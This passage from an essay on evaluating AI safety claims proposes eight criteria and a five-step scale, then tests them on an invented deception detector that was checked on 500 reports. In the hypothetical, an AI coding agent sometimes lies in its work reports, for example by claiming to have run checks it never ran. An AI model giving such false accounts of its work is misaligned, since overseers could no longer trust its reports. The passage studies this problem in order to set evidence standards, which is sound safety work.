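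A high score shows only that a claim is easy to check, as Navaie intends. A paper could score 16 out of 16 by thoroughly documenting a method that fails half the time. The rule on independent verification is also too lenient for deployment decisions. Under the detailed scoring instructions, authors can earn full marks by releasing materials designed for hostile testing, inviting outsiders to use them and defining a clear protocol, even if nobody accepts the invitation. The summary version of the rule, however, requires some evidence that outsiders have used the materials.

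Vishwarupe and colleagues set out three tiers in which what authors may claim depends on what reviewers can inspect. In the first, authors publish everything needed to rerun the test and may draw ordinary conclusions from it. In the second, publication would be dangerous, so confidential reviewers inspect the material and the authors may make a strong but qualified claim. In the third, not even confidential reviewers can see the evidence, so authors may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

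In the worked example, an invented submission about weapons, testers used the version of the model intended for launch but relaxed its refusals and switched off the surrounding safety software. This is a sensible way to find out what the model could do at worst, but it does not measure how often customers would get dangerous help. The submission also mentions 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident. Outsiders cannot inspect those records, so they serve only as context.

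Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote the tiers for conference papers. A company can avoid them by publishing on its own blog, but a funder or regulator could still apply them to the blog post. The tiers have no pass mark, so a claim can have excellent public evidence and still describe a technique that fails too often for the proposed use.

### Eight criteria

The criteria below combine parts of these instruments. They are only a proposal, and nobody has tested whether claims that meet them hold up better than others. Navaie admits the same about the eight principles.

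| Criterion | Pass rule | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | The claim names the technique, the behaviour, the model version, the conditions of use and the decision it should support | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Failure limit fixed before testing | A dated document sets the highest acceptable failure rate, and the 95% upper bound from the tests is no higher | Navaie, for choosing measures in advance |
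| Test on the model to be deployed | Testers used the version and settings that users will get, or measured the effect of every difference | Vishwarupe and colleagues; Lavin and colleagues |
| Testers rewarded for finding failures | People who gain by finding a failure have tried to cause one and reported how they tried | Navaie |
| Independent replication | A separate team has obtained the result on its own test cases | Navaie |
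| All results reported | The claimant lists every version and every test, including the failures | Navaie |
| Interests declared | Everyone who ran or reviewed the tests names their funding, shares and special access | Navaie |
| Expiry date | The claim lapses on a stated date, or sooner if the model, its tools or its use changes | Lavin and colleagues |

The failure limit should depend on how much harm a failure would do, and the people who would be harmed should have a say in setting it. A developer that sets the limit alone can choose one it already meets, and is very likely to if it has already seen the results.

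Replication and hostile testing are separate criteria because they catch different errors. A second team that repeats a test can show that the first result was luck or a mistake. Hostile testers look for conditions that the first team never tried. Many of the 12 published defences that failed under stronger attacks in 2025 might well have passed their original tests again.

A claimant who owns millions of dollars of shares can still meet the rule on interests by declaring them. A judge uses the declaration to decide where to look harder, and the other criteria to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

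Claims about alignment need an expiry date partly because oversight is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Five steps to general use

Requiring every early experiment to meet all eight criteria would stop much useful research, so the scale below adds them in stages. A claim reaches the highest step whose requirements it fully meets, and exceeding one criterion does not make up for failing another.

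| Step | What the claim must meet | What people may then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory result | Written scope; interests declared | Study the technique further |
| 2. Confirmed result | Step 1, all results reported and independent replication | Pay to develop it |
| 3. Supervised trial | Step 2, a test on the model to be deployed and testers rewarded for finding failures | Run it on real work with every existing safeguard still in place |
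| 4. Limited use | Step 3, a failure limit and an expiry date | Rely on it for one named use and a fixed number of cases |
| 5. General use | All eight criteria again for the wider use, with the results of the limited use | Rely on it wherever the written scope applies |

A failure limit is required only from step 4, because nobody depends on the technique before then. The step 3 trial can provide some of the tests needed to show that the technique meets the limit.

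### A detector that missed nothing in 500 tests

Suppose a company sells banks an AI agent that writes software. After each job the agent reports what it did, and a programmer at the bank reads the new code before installing it. The agent sometimes lies in its reports, for example by claiming to have run checks that it never ran. The company builds a detector that examines the agent's internal activity for signs of deception. In a test, the detector flags all 500 reports that the company's staff had labelled deceptive. The company announces that the detector is ready and that programmers can stop reading code when it raises no alarm.

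The company expects the agent to write 100 million reports a year, of which about one in 100 will contain a lie. The detector will therefore encounter about a million reports a year that contain a lie.

Let p be the detector's true miss rate, meaning the share of lies it fails to flag. The chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 500 tests it is about 0.6%, because 0.994 multiplied by itself 500 times is roughly 0.05. A quick way to find the bound is to divide 3 by the number of tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, provided they had more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 patients and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3%.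 (The 0.4% limit given earlier for 1,000 clean runs comes from a slightly more cautious formula. The surgeons' rule would give 0.3%.)

A miss rate of 0.6% would let through 6,000 of the million lies. The detector may miss far fewer, or none, since 0.6% is the highest rate the tests have not ruled out. But a bank that stops reading code is exposed to the true rate, whatever it is. Suppose the company and the banks had agreed on a limit of 1 in 100,000, or ten missed lies in a million. Showing that the detector meets this limit would take about 300,000 tests without a miss, 600 times as many as the company ran. If there were one miss, the company would need about 474,000 tests in total, with no other misses.

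Well-known safety tests are also too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, leaves an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets reviewed has 2,100. A detector that missed one lie in 1,000 would be a hundred times worse than the banks' limit, yet it would have a 61% chance of missing nothing in the company's 500 tests.

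### What the calculation assumes

The 0.6% figure is right only if the 500 tests are independent. If the company wrote ten stories and changed the names and amounts 50 times in each, it may have learned little more than it would have from ten tests. Ten tests with no misses rule out only miss rates above about 26%.

The test reports must also contain the kind of lies the agent tells at work. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all from Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of deception and honesty they would need. A model that says something false may simply be mistaken. If the testers told it to lie, the detector may be recognising obedience instead of an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues think the proposed workarounds are valuable but probably not enough on their own.

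Doubtful labels are the most serious weakness in the company's evidence, because adding more tests of the same kind would not correct them. They also make a large test laborious. If confirming that a report is a lie takes ten minutes, labelling 300,000 reports takes 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person.

The calculation also assumes that the company did not try many detectors and announce the one that happened to get a perfect score. A judge can check this because a claimant must report every version.

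A miss rate also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the company's detector flags 2% of honest reports. With 99 million honest reports a year, it would raise about two million false alarms, twice the number of lies. Programmers who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore them, so the company needs a limit on false alarms too.

Finally, the bound applies to one lie at a time. If an agent lied 100 times during a long project and each lie had an independent 0.6% chance of getting through, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one did. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a clean record limits the risk of a whole series of actions only if the judge also has a model of how much harm failures do. A missed lie about a spelling correction may do no harm, while one about a payment check could cost a bank millions.

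Proving part of a system reliable can reduce the number of tests needed. For a limit of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calls for about three billion clean runs, then shows how to reduce that number by proving most of a program correct and testing only the rest. Suppose the banks had software that compared the agent's reports with its activity logs, and a proof that this software would expose 99% of the lies. Only the remaining 1% would depend on the detector, which could miss one in 1,000 of those and still meet the overall limit. Confirming that miss rate would take about 3,000 clean tests instead of 300,000. All 3,000 would have to use lies that the logs do not expose, which are probably the subtlest.

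### Scoring the claim

The rest of the company's invented evidence is mixed.

| Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | The claim covers version 4 of the agent, reports on banking software, and the decision to stop reading code that raises no alarm | Pass |
| Failure limit fixed before testing | The limit of 1 in 100,000 predates the tests, but the upper bound is 0.6% | Fail |
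| Test on the model to be deployed | The company trained the agent further after the tests and did not repeat them | Fail |
| Testers rewarded for finding failures | Only the detector's developers tried to fool it | Fail |
| Independent replication | A university team, paying its own costs, found no misses among 200 new lies | Pass |
| All results reported | The company describes four earlier detectors and the lies they missed | Pass |
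| Interests declared | The developers disclose their shares, and the university team discloses its free access to the agent | Pass |
| Expiry date | None | Fail |

The claim is at step 2. The result is confirmed and deserves development funding, but the banks should refuse to rely on it and their programmers should keep reading the code. Adding the university's 200 tests to the company's 500 lowers the upper bound only to about 0.43%, still more than 400 times the limit.

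The company could reach step 3 fairly soon by repeating its tests on the current agent and paying outsiders for every lie they get past the detector. A supervised trial would then provide much better evidence than another set of invented lies. In less than four months, the agent would write 30 million reports containing about 300,000 lies, and the programmers reading the code could look for any the detector missed. They would not notice every one, so the trial would probably overstate the detector's accuracy. The company could measure how many the programmers overlook by planting known lies among the reports.

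The detector may be excellent, and this decision does not show otherwise. The banks also did not need to find out whether the developers' shares had influenced the announcement, because there were too few tests for the proposed use regardless of who ran them.

### Objections

A company can satisfy a checklist without making its product any safer. It might negotiate a lenient failure limit, describe the scope so narrowly that the test becomes easy, or generate 300,000 near-copies of one lie. Navaie suggests countermeasures including random audits of research materials, a lottery that selects important claims for outside verification, and digital fingerprints that show whether anyone has altered a file since its release. These help, but Navaie concedes that rich organisations could still produce convincing paperwork with little substance.

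A lottery would also have to select many claims to deter anyone by itself. In the first example of the announcement model, the researcher benefited from announcing early unless the chance of exposure was above 60%, so checking one claim in ten would not deter them unless other people were also likely to expose a failure. Outside testers who write their own cases are a better defence against near-copies, because the company cannot prepare for cases it has not seen.

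Delay can also do harm. Suppose some banks already install the agent's code without reading it. Every lie now gets through, whereas a detector that missed one in five would catch 800,000 of the million. Making those banks wait for 300,000 clean tests would be foolish. They should start using the detector at once under a written exception with an end date and a named person responsible for it, much as Browne and Bailey would allow for an urgent military need. The exception should not let anyone remove another safeguard or give the agent more dangerous work. With those limits, the main drawbacks of using an unproven detector are false alarms and the risk that staff become careless because they trust it.

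Secrecy is a harder problem, because some tests would help criminals if a company published them. Navaie would have a small committee decide what to withhold, with at least one named reviewer from outside the company for any important safety claim. The members would sign a public record of the kinds of material withheld and set a date or condition for reconsidering. That is much better than leaving the company to decide privately. But Navaie also allows a documented exception to the full requirements for a claim used to justify deployment, so the company might not have to weaken the claim even though outsiders could not check part of the evidence. The rule from Vishwarupe and colleagues is safer for anyone who relies on the claim, because authors must claim less if no outsider can see the evidence. However, reviewers are scarce, and the confidential panel they propose would start with at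 most five papers at each conference.

Strict reviewers have interests too. A tester who earns a fee for each failure may exaggerate trivial ones, a rival company may demand endless tests, and a charity that raises money to study deception may prefer to hear that detectors do not work. The criteria should therefore apply to critics. Anyone who claims that a detector is broken should say which version she tested, report the attacks that failed, and declare her interests. If she supplies the lie that the detector missed, a judge does not have to trust her motives, because anyone with access to the detector can repeat the test. The testers and the people who set the failure limit should also come from different organisations, so that a tester cannot create more work for herself by tightening the limit.

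The cost of meeting the criteria could favour large companies, which can afford more tests than a university or a startup. Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, and that public bodies provide computing time for repeating experiments. A small team with a promising technique could then reach step 2 without paying for its own replication. The technique would still need larger tests before anyone relied on it in a bank. The company that expects to profit from the sale is the obvious one to pay for them, provided that it does not choose the testers.
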